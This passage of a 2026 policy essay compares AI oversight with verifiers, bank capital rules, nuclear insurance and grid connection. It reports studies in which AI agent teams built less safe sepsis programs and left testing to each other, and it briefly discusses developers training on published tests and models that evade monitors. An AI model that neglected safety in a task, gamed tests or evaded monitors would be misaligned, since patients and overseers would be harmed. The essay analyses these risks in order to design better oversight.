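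The verifiers resemble notified bodies but would have less power. A device maker generally can't sell a risky device without a notified body's certificate. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary, not the verifier, could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If a verifier reported that a developer's precautions were poor, the developer could keep working unless the Secretary found that the danger was imminent.

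Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would instead start with government examiners and add licensed private verifiers only once the market was strong enough to resist capture. That could take a long time, because verifiers would have about five customers, and one that lost a customer might lose a fifth of its business. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for compulsory, independent audits under safety standards set by the government.

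In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of release in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

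The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took before the 2008 financial crisis from the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by putting more public than industry members on its board. It also has over 3,000 member firms, few of which could threaten its budget, and the SEC approves its rules. A similar AI body with five main members would be much easier to pressure. The paper proposes using only non-industry money to write the safety standards and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for spies, a greater risk than FINRA has faced.

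### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checkers also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

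The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he had communicated with them. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

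Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers shared something they shouldn't have. A developer needs to protect secrets such as model weights, even from evaluators. But whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to tell METR less when they aren't sure what the rules allow, and METR can't easily find out what they leave out.

A contract or law could reduce the uncertainty by listing what staff may tell an evaluator. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

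## Bank capital: buffers against loss

Examiners inside a bank can't judge every loan, so regulators also require the bank to have enough capital (its owners' stake) to survive the bad ones. Suppose a bank lends $200 million, using $188 million from depositors and $12 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders' stake shrinks to $7 million and the depositors lose nothing. The depositors, or the fund that insures them, lose money only if the bank's losses exceed $12 million.

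A bank lends out its capital along with the money it borrows, but never has to pay the capital back. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, so capital is an expensive way to fund loans, and banks usually want less of it than regulators do.

### The capital ratio

The Basel Committee sets the international standard, which each country then writes into its own rules:

core capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 4.5% + 2.5% = 7%

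Core capital is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. The 4.5% is a hard minimum, while the 2.5% is a buffer that a bank may use up if it accepts limits on its dividends. The largest banks also face a surcharge, which averages 2.7% for the eight biggest American banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
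|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $100m | 100% | $100m |
| Mortgages | $100m | 35% | $35m |
| Total | $200m | | $135m |

This bank needs 7% of $135 million, or $9.45 million, in capital. If it replaced $50 million of the mortgages with corporate loans, its loans would still total $200 million, but it would need about $11.7 million in capital.

Fixed weights are crude. If every corporate loan has a weight of 100%, a bank needs no more capital to lend to a struggling restaurant chain than to lend the same amount to a healthy manufacturer, even though it can charge the restaurant chain much more interest.

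### Banks' own models and the output floor

Since the 2004 revision of the Basel rules, supervisors have been able to let a bank estimate the risk of its own loans. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year and how much the bank would lose if that happened. A formula then uses these estimates to calculate how much capital the bank needs to cover its losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Before approving a model, supervisors check that the bank has at least five years of default records, that independent staff have validated the model, and that the bank uses the estimates in its own lending decisions.

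Small changes in a bank's estimates can change the risk weight substantially. If a bank expects 1% of its mortgages to default in a year and to lose 20% of each loan that defaults, the formula gives a weight of about 25%. If it expects only 0.5% to default, the weight falls to about 16%. The bank therefore profits from optimistic estimates, and supervisors may need years of defaults to prove them wrong.

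In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers. It calculated that a bank with a true capital ratio of 10% could report anything from 8% to 12%, depending on how cautious its models were. Most banks were closer to 10%, and the Committee attributed about three quarters of the variation in banks' actual risk weights to differences in what they owned. But in a similar exercise with trading portfolios, some banks' models produced capital requirements more than twice as high as others' for the same investments.

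Honest disagreement could explain some of this. But Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied American loans that several banks had made jointly, and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that loans German banks assessed with their own models defaulted more often than the models predicted. The banks had charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk.

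In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which means a bank can't use its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. Suppose the bank in the example uses a model to calculate its risk-weighted assets and gets $70 million. The floor is 72.5% of $135 million, or about $97.9 million, so the bank must use that figure. Its required core capital rises from $4.9 million to about $6.9 million, still below the $9.45 million required under standard weights.

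The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if supervisors don't find the mistake. But it also stops a bank with unusually safe loans from reducing its capital requirement any further.

Supervisors trust banks' models more when they can check them quickly. For investments that a bank trades every day, the model predicts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate model's prediction two or three times. After five such days, supervisors start to raise the capital requirement, and after ten they presume the model is faulty. Nobody can check an estimate of one-in-a-thousand-year loan losses this way.

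### The American and European rules in December 2026

In March 2026, American regulators proposed largely replacing banks' own models for lending with a single set of standard weights. The weights would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The proposal would keep models for trading losses, with a standard method as a fallback, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026).

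These banks now calculate their requirement both ways and must meet the stricter result. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the regulators' estimates for the nine banks affected. Risk-weighted assets for credit are $4.9 trillion under the banks' models and $7.2 trillion under the current standard weights. The totals are much closer because the models-based method adds $1.7 trillion for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems and similar problems.

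Banks would still do some self-assessment. A corporate loan could get a weight of 65% if the bank's own system rated the borrower investment grade. The bank would have to use the same ratings in important business decisions, update them at least once a year and have them independently validated. This concedes much less than letting the bank calculate the weight itself, because the bank can only choose between fixed weights.

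Replacing models with standard weights doesn't necessarily make the rules strict. The Congressional Research Service says this proposal would require the largest banks to hold 1.6% more capital, but that other recent changes would turn the increase into a net cut of about 6%. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

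The EU still lets banks use their own models and is phasing in the output floor. The floor is 55% in 2026 and should reach 72.5% in 2030, with relief for some loans until the end of 2032. The full floor would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average rise of 8%, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025).

The American decision not to have an output floor has made it harder for the EU to keep its own, Wilkes reported in *Europe's next chore* (2026). One option is to make the temporary relief permanent, which would give banks the biggest cut by 2033, according to Walker's *Rewriting the output floor* (2026). The European Banking Authority hoped to send the Commission its advice on revising the capital rules before the end of the year.

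Competition has already weakened the EU's new rules on trading losses. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed them several times, most recently to January 2027. In June the Commission adopted a temporary multiplier that would cancel the increase in required capital for affected banks, citing likely delays in other countries. A government that limited how far AI developers could rely on their own risk assessments would probably face similar pressure if rival countries set no limit.

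### Stress tests

Capital ratios describe a bank's present position, while a stress test estimates how a severe recession would change it. The Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical recession and uses its own models to project each large bank's losses. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by a third.

The stress test results help set each bank's capital requirement. If the test shows a bank's core capital ratio falling from 12% to 9%, and the bank plans dividends worth another half a percentage point, its buffer becomes 3.5% instead of the usual 2.5%. The bank then needs a ratio of at least 8%, before any surcharge. Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul* reported that the biggest banks passed the June 2026 test.

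How reassuring it is to pass a stress test depends on how good the test's scenario and model are. Before 2008, a federal office called OFHEO ran a stress test on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Both met the capital requirement based on that test at the end of June 2008. The government took them over in September and eventually put in about $190 billion.

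W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, blame two mistakes for the test's failure. OFHEO's scenario for house prices was too mild, and it never updated its model of mortgage defaults while the test was in force, even though lending had become much riskier. OFHEO also had to publish the test in enough detail for others to run it, and took nearly ten years to write the rule, which made the test transparent but hard to change.

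The Federal Reserve voted 6–1 on 30 September to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Outsiders may catch a bad assumption, but banks will also know more about how to arrange their investments to do well on the test. The problem would be worse for AI, because a developer could train its model directly on a published test. A regulator could publish the kinds of attack it tests for and the pass mark while keeping the individual tasks secret.

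### Automatic limits as capital falls

Regulators are often slow to punish a bank that might still recover, so American rules attach consequences to particular levels of capital. The figures below are for a bank with the standard 2.5% buffer.

| Core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | No automatic limits |
| Above 6.375%, up to 7% | Dividends, share buybacks and executive bonuses together may use at most 60% of recent profits |
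| Above 5.75%, up to 6.375% | At most 40% |
| Above 5.125%, up to 5.75% | At most 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | Normally none |
| Below 4.5% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Below 3% | Regulators must take stronger action, such as making it raise capital or replace its managers |

If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets, regulators must normally close it or take control within 90 days.

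The early steps affect the shareholders and executives who can do something about the problem. If the example bank started with $9.45 million of core capital and lost $1 million, its ratio would fall to about 6.3% and it could pay out at most 40% of its profits. This limit would apply without the regulator having to decide that the managers had done anything wrong.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that automatic limits help only if they are based on the right measurement and take effect before a bank is in trouble. Its parent company reported a core capital ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, so it faced none of these limits. But bonds that it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, nearly as much as its total equity of $16 billion. Under the rules, the capital ratio did not include that loss. In March 2023, depositors withdrew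 $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next morning.

The March 2026 proposals would fix part of the measurement problem by making banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count more of their unrealised losses. The change would cover bonds that a bank might sell, but not those it says it will hold to maturity.

### Losses too large or too rare for capital

A bank automatically loses money on a bad loan. But if a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear the losses unless a court makes the developer pay. Capital requirements for AI developers would therefore do little for victims without clear rules on liability.

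With those rules, capital buffers could work for limited harms. If a coding agent deletes a customer's records and causes $2 million of damage, a developer with enough money can pay for it. A requirement to hold funds would mainly matter for smaller companies, which might otherwise go bankrupt and leave the customer with nothing.

No AI developer could hold enough capital to pay for an engineered pandemic as costly as COVID-19, which David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Nor would payment bring back the dead. The threat of bankruptcy might still make a developer more careful, but a company can lose only what it has. It therefore has little more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost a hundred times its value than one that would cost twice its value.

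Banks have records of millions of mortgages, but regulators have no AI catastrophes from which to calculate risk weights. Suppose five AI companies have each operated for four years without a trillion-dollar catastrophe. If the risk were constant and independent, those 20 company-years would only show, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk per company was below about 14%. A fair insurance premium for each company could be anything from almost nothing to about $140 billion a year. The real uncertainty is greater because the models are becoming more capable.

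Operational risk is the closest parallel in banking to AI risk, since it includes rare, very large losses. Regulators once let banks model it, but the results varied too much to be useful. The American proposal would instead base most of the capital requirement on how much business a bank does. An AI regulator could charge developers according to their revenue or computing power. That would raise money for victims, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

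### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could provide more money than one company's capital, and insurers might inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should be liable, up to a limit, for catastrophes even when they are not at fault, and should have to insure against that liability. He modelled the proposal on the liability rules for nuclear power.

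Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, in 1957. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents and would cover only $60 million, so Congress added a government guarantee and capped the industry's liability. Today the operator of each large nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must pay up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, well within the limit.

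This history shows that insurers can cover a new technology without loss data if they limit how much they might have to pay. Sharing the cost also gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, and the industry's property insurer uses the inspection results when setting premiums.

Japan's experience shows the limits of this approach. Its law put no cap on reactor operators' liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover per site. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times as much. The state had already taken control of the operator, TEPCO, in 2012 to keep it from collapsing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that the ways a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI are useful lessons. In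 this case, if a government requires less insurance than the harm could cost, taxpayers or victims will bear the rest.

Insurers have been wary of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The newspaper had also reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be less than the private cover at one American nuclear plant.

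Insurers worry especially about many claims at once. They can pay for a large loss at one company with premiums from thousands of others, but a flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses at all of them on the same day. The stress tests on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac missed a similar danger. Mortgages that had seemed fairly independent defaulted together when house prices fell across the country.

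Some insurers sell narrower cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies against chatbot errors in 2025. Compulsory insurance would be most useful for such harms, because they are frequent enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for insurers to cover. For catastrophes, it would mostly guarantee victims a first payment and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer. Insurers would have less reason to inspect if the government covered all losses above a low limit. If a legislature replaced approval with insurance, it would be relying on inspectors who care mainly about the part of the loss they have to pay.

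### Safeguards in place of capital

The structure of bank capital rules is more useful for AI than the capital itself. A regulator could require stronger safeguards as a model's capabilities rise, limit how far developers can rely on their own assessments, and decide beforehand what happens when a safeguard weakens.

Suppose there are four levels of safeguards, from basic filters at level 1 to tightly restricted access at level 4. The regulator's standard hacking and biology tests put a new model at level 4, but the developer concludes from its own, more detailed analysis that level 2 is enough. A rule like the output floor would let the developer's analysis lower the requirement by only one level, to level 3. The regulator could enforce this without finding a flaw in the developer's analysis. As with banks, some developers with sound analysis would have to pay for safeguards they didn't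 need.

A developer could earn permission to use its own assessments by making predictions that outsiders can check. For example, it might predict that its classifier will miss 1% of a certain kind of attack. If testers make 250 randomly chosen attempts, two or three should succeed. If ten succeed, the developer would lose that permission until it fixed its assessments. Like the daily check on trading models, this would work only for common failures.

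Automatic limits could start while the safeguards still met the legal minimum. If the law required a classifier to block at least 95% of test attacks and added a buffer up to 99%, a developer whose classifier blocked 97% could keep serving existing customers but could not give the model new tools or release a more capable one. Below 95%, the developer would have to restrict access. It would know these consequences in advance, unlike Anthropic when it received the Commerce Secretary's letter in June.

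Any limit based on the problems a developer finds gives the developer a reason to look less hard, much as a bank may put off admitting that a loan has gone bad. Outside testers could reduce this temptation by secretly planting violations. If the developer's monitors caught 80 of 100 planted violations and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones in total. This estimate assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones, which would be false if the model were good at evading monitors.

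AI safeguards also can't be added together as capital can. A bank can use the same $1 million to absorb a loss on a mortgage, a fraud or a bad trade. An AI developer can't make up for poor protection of its weights with a better classifier, because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the classifier. A single safety ratio would hide this weakness, so a regulator would need a separate minimum for each danger.

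## Grid connection: effects on the shared system

A power plant that works properly can still cause blackouts for people who don't buy its electricity, so grid operators have to study a new plant together with everything already connected to the grid. Bank capital rules, by contrast, deal mainly with a bank's own losses.

Supply on a grid must match demand from second to second. When supply falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal level (60 hertz in North America). If the frequency drops far enough, automatic switches cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Power also spreads over every path between plant and customer, in proportions that depend on the electrical properties of the lines. A new plant can therefore overload another company's line many miles away.

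### From application to first power

FERC standardised the procedure for plants larger than 20 megawatts (MW) in Order 2003 and rewrote much of it in Order 2023. Operators used to study applications one at a time, in order of arrival. They now study them in groups called clusters. FERC describes these main steps:

1. The developer applies, pays deposits and shows that it controls at least 90% of the site. It also gives the operator a computer model of the plant.
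2. The operator has 150 days to simulate the grid with the whole cluster added, and then divides the cost of any upgrades among the developers.
3. Developers that continue must control their whole site. The operator carries out a facilities study, which works out the design and cost of the new equipment in detail.
4. The developer and the operator sign an interconnection agreement.
5. They build the plant and the upgrades, and test them before the plant starts selling power.

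The deposits grow as an application advances, to discourage developers from applying for plants they may never build. Linklaters' *FERC Adopts Major Interconnection Process Reforms* puts them at up to 10% of a developer's share of the upgrade costs before the facilities study and 20% at signing. Operators also face penalties of $1,000 to $2,500 for each day a study is late, according to ACORE (2023), a renewable energy trade group.

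In the cluster study, a power-flow simulation calculates how much each line would carry, first with everything working and then with each important piece of equipment out of service in turn. A short-circuit simulation checks whether circuit breakers could still interrupt the current if a line failed. If a breaker can interrupt 40,000 amperes and the new plant raises the highest possible current from 37,000 to 42,000, the breaker must be replaced. A stability simulation shows whether the generators stay in step and the voltage recovers in the first seconds after a failure.

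The final tests can't check all of this. On a conventional generator, engineers may change the voltage by 5% and record how the machine responds. They won't short-circuit a major power line to see whether the plant stays on, so they rely on the developer's model to predict that.

### Two lines and 450 megawatts

Suppose a 250 MW plant supplies a city over two identical lines, each able to carry 400 MW. A developer wants to build a 200 MW plant next to the existing one.

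| Situation | Load on each working line | Within the 400 MW limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Old plant, both lines working | 125 MW | Yes |
| Old plant, one line out | 250 MW | Yes |
| Both plants, both lines working | 225 MW | Yes |
| Both plants, one line out | 450 MW | No |

When two lines carry power from a new plant and lightning disables one, the other has to carry everything. The extra load heats the remaining line and makes it sag. Contact between sagging lines and overgrown trees in Ohio helped start the 2003 blackout. An inspector who looked only at the new plant would miss this risk because the plant itself has no fault.

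Now suppose the upgrade costs $20 million, and the cluster includes another 200 MW plant farther away that would send only 50 MW through these lines. Order 2023 requires operators to divide the cost in proportion to each plant's effect on the equipment that needs upgrading. The nearer plant would pay $16 million and the farther one $4 million, although they are the same size.

If the farther plant dropped out, the nearer one would have to pay the full $20 million, but if the nearer plant dropped out, nobody would need the upgrade. When a developer leaves, operators therefore have to repeat some studies, and they charge the developer a penalty if its departure significantly affects the cost or timing of other projects. Under the old one-at-a-time method, a 150 MW plant could have used all the spare capacity for free and left the next applicant to pay for the whole upgrade.

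### Conditional connection and ride-through

Upgrades can take years, so FERC's standard agreement lets a plant start before they are finished, at whatever output the operator's studies show to be safe. The new plant in the example could run at up to 150 MW. The operator might also allow the full 200 MW while both lines work, if an automatic control cuts the output to 150 MW as soon as one fails. The developer could then sell more power, but the city's supply would depend on the control working.

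Every plant also has to cope with short circuits elsewhere on the grid, called faults. Protective equipment usually disconnects a faulty line in less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage dips over a wide area in the meantime. *Ride-through* standards require plants to stay connected during such a dip. Operators keep enough spare generation to replace the largest single loss they expect, such as one big power station. If dozens of plants disconnect during the same dip, their combined loss may exceed this reserve.

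Conventional generators are heavy spinning machines that tend to keep running through a dip. Solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices whose response depends on their software. If many plants use the same settings, they may all respond to a fault in the same way.

### Blue Cut and Odessa

On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared it in about 0.04 seconds, as it should. The fault didn't cut off any solar plant, but plants across the region suddenly reduced their output by 1,178 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid reliability standards under FERC's oversight, investigated. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) gives three causes:

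- About 700 MW shut off because inverters measured the frequency wrongly. The fault distorted the electrical wave, and the inverters calculated a frequency of 57 hertz or less. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.
- About 450 MW came from inverters that stopped supplying current whenever the voltage was more than 10% away from normal.
- About 100 MW shut off to protect the inverters from too much current, for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

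The frequency error arose partly because many manufacturers misread a NERC standard. The standard allowed a generator to disconnect immediately at 57 hertz, but they thought it required this. They had set the inverters to act within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one full wave. Standard stability simulations don't reproduce the shape of each wave, so they would not have shown the error even if the developer had entered every setting correctly.

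When the local utility and grid operator searched their records, they found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017.

Texas had a similar event on 9 May 2021, when a fault near Odessa led solar plants up to 200 miles away to lose over 1,100 MW of output, according to NERC (2021). The fault was in a transformer at a gas-fired plant (pv magazine USA, *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed*, 2022). In June 2022, another fault near Odessa led to a loss of about 2,500 MW, including about 1,700 MW of solar. NERC traced the two events to several different protective settings and found that many of the models the owners had submitted couldn't reproduce how their plants had behaved.

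The problem continued in 2023, when nine solar plants in Utah lost 921 MW of output. NERC complained that owners often weren't fixing performance problems. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more losses in the first half of 2024, each after a fault that protective equipment had cleared properly. The largest was 1,046 MW.

### Checking models against measurements

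Regulators had started to require ride-through before NERC published its findings on Blue Cut. National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages* mentions an earlier FERC rule, Order 828, which covered small generators. In 2023, FERC's Order 2023 required new inverter-based plants to ride through disturbances and provide more accurate models. In Order 901, issued the same year, FERC directed NERC to write standards on data, models, studies and performance for these plants, including many already connected.

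FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (February 2026) distinguishes *verification*, which compares a model with the equipment's documents and settings, from *validation*, which compares the model's predictions with measurements. Verification would have confirmed that the Blue Cut inverters had a 57-hertz setting, while validation against a real fault could have shown that they measured the frequency wrongly. Planners must now compare their model of the whole system with its actual behaviour at least every 24 months.

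Some older plants don't have to supply the most detailed kind of model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Grid operators objected that they couldn't assess reliability properly without these models. NERC replied that building the models would require owners to deliberately stress their plants, which would be expensive and could endanger the grid. FERC sided with NERC. Even where the physics is well understood, operators sometimes have to rely on a generic model because testing the real equipment is too risky.

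### Data centres that disconnect together

On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Equipment at both ends automatically tried to reconnect the line several times, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data centres switched to their own backup power, according to NERC's *Incident Review*.

Many of the data centres used a similar control rule. After three voltage dips within a minute, the data centre switched to backup power and stayed there until somebody reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours. The rule is sensible for one data centre because it protects the computers from a grid that seems unreliable. But NERC found that grid operators hadn't anticipated the simultaneous loss. Power Magazine points out that the resulting trouble on the grid doesn't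 show up as a problem in a data centre's own log.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. After a line failed in Northern Virginia, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. This pushed the voltage up, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM put the overall drop in demand at about 3,800 MW, the largest such event in its history. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no major damage. PJM said the data centres should have stayed connected, since the original fault had cleared normally.

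No mandatory NERC standard required them to. Six days earlier, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) had given NERC until 31 December to submit its first standards for data centres and similar users. PJM expects ride-through requirements to follow in 2027, by which time many more data centres will have connected. David Souder, who runs PJM's system operations, said the requirements need to be in place "before the load comes on the system".

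### Federal rules for large electricity users

In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider standard connection rules for large electricity users, including data centres. That December FERC set out how data centres sharing a site with a power plant could connect in PJM's region, according to *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* by Haskell, Snyder and colleagues.

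On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose changes within 60 days. It did not impose the single national rule that the Trump administration had suggested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026). The order to California's operator, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), covers new industrial and commercial customers that need at least 50 MW at one site. It addresses how operators should study these new customers and how to keep other customers from paying for the new customers' upgrades. It would also give conditional service to customers willing to use less power when the grid is under strain.

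PJM had also proposed cutting power to large users that didn't bring new generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). A joint study makes sense because a data centre next to a new plant may use power that would otherwise overload a line.

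### A thousand agents on one model

AI agents that run on the same model resemble the Virginia data centres, because one event may trigger the same response in all of them. Suppose 1,000 businesses each use an agent that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail on a typical day, and 30 or more almost never do. If all the agents use one model and fail only when its developer releases a bad update, the average could still be 10 a day, but all 1,000 would fail together on one day in a hundred.

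A regulator who tested the agents separately would measure the same 1% failure rate in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would have to know which agents share a model and what could make them fail together, much as engineers look for shared causes of failure in an aircraft's backup systems.

Agents can also interfere with each other by making the same reasonable choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents using the same model shared resources that could complete eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. That average rose to 7.25 when the researchers gave each agent a different number in its instructions, and fell to 5.12 when they gave all nine the same number. The different numbers helped agents spread out instead of crowding onto the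 same option. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice with or without a number, so the method doesn't always work.

### Teams that share a goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

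Teams built programs that were less safe than those built by single agents. Each arrangement had about 30 runs with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

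In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A regulator who had tested only single agents, or only the recommender, would have had little warning of how Mythos Preview's teams would handle the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the recommender. The analysis alone can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and another AI model had identified them by reading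 the transcripts.

But the experiments with remedies support the explanation. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The study covered only Claude models, and the researchers chose tasks where earlier work had already found a gap, so its figures probably don't represent agent teams in general.

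### Agents that serve different people

Agents often have to share a calendar or a budget with other people's agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared a coordinator, which was one agent serving everybody, with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

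| Shared resource | What the score measures | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes finished in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

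In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator fulfilled one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Larger teams could perform worse because many agents did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results for every team size.

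Separate agents did well in some conditions. At the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all the scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The remedies varied by setting, so a regulator couldn't fix the problem everywhere with a single rule.

One remedy resembles a condition of grid connection. In the group-booking setting, agents often completed an order before reading another agent's message about a special request. The researchers reran the failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 fulfilled 73.1% of the requests, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without changes and 47.4% when only a lead agent could check out. The block did not require improving the model, because the booking platform could enforce it on every agent.

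### A connection study for AI agents

A platform that handles bookings for several clinics might already serve 500 AI agents acting for patients when a developer asks to connect 5,000 more, all using one new model. The platform could test the new agents in a copy of its system, alongside simulated versions of the existing ones, and measure whether urgent patients still got appointments. It could then repeat the test with the new model's service failing for ten minutes, to see whether patients could still book by phone and whether 5,000 agents retrying at once would overload the platform.

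If the full number of agents caused problems in the test, the platform could admit only 500 new agents until it had more computing capacity or staff. It could also set a ride-through rule that required agents to keep a patient's place during a short outage and reconnect after random delays. Once the agents were in use, the platform could compare the results with the test's predictions and correct the simulation, as grid planners now have to do.

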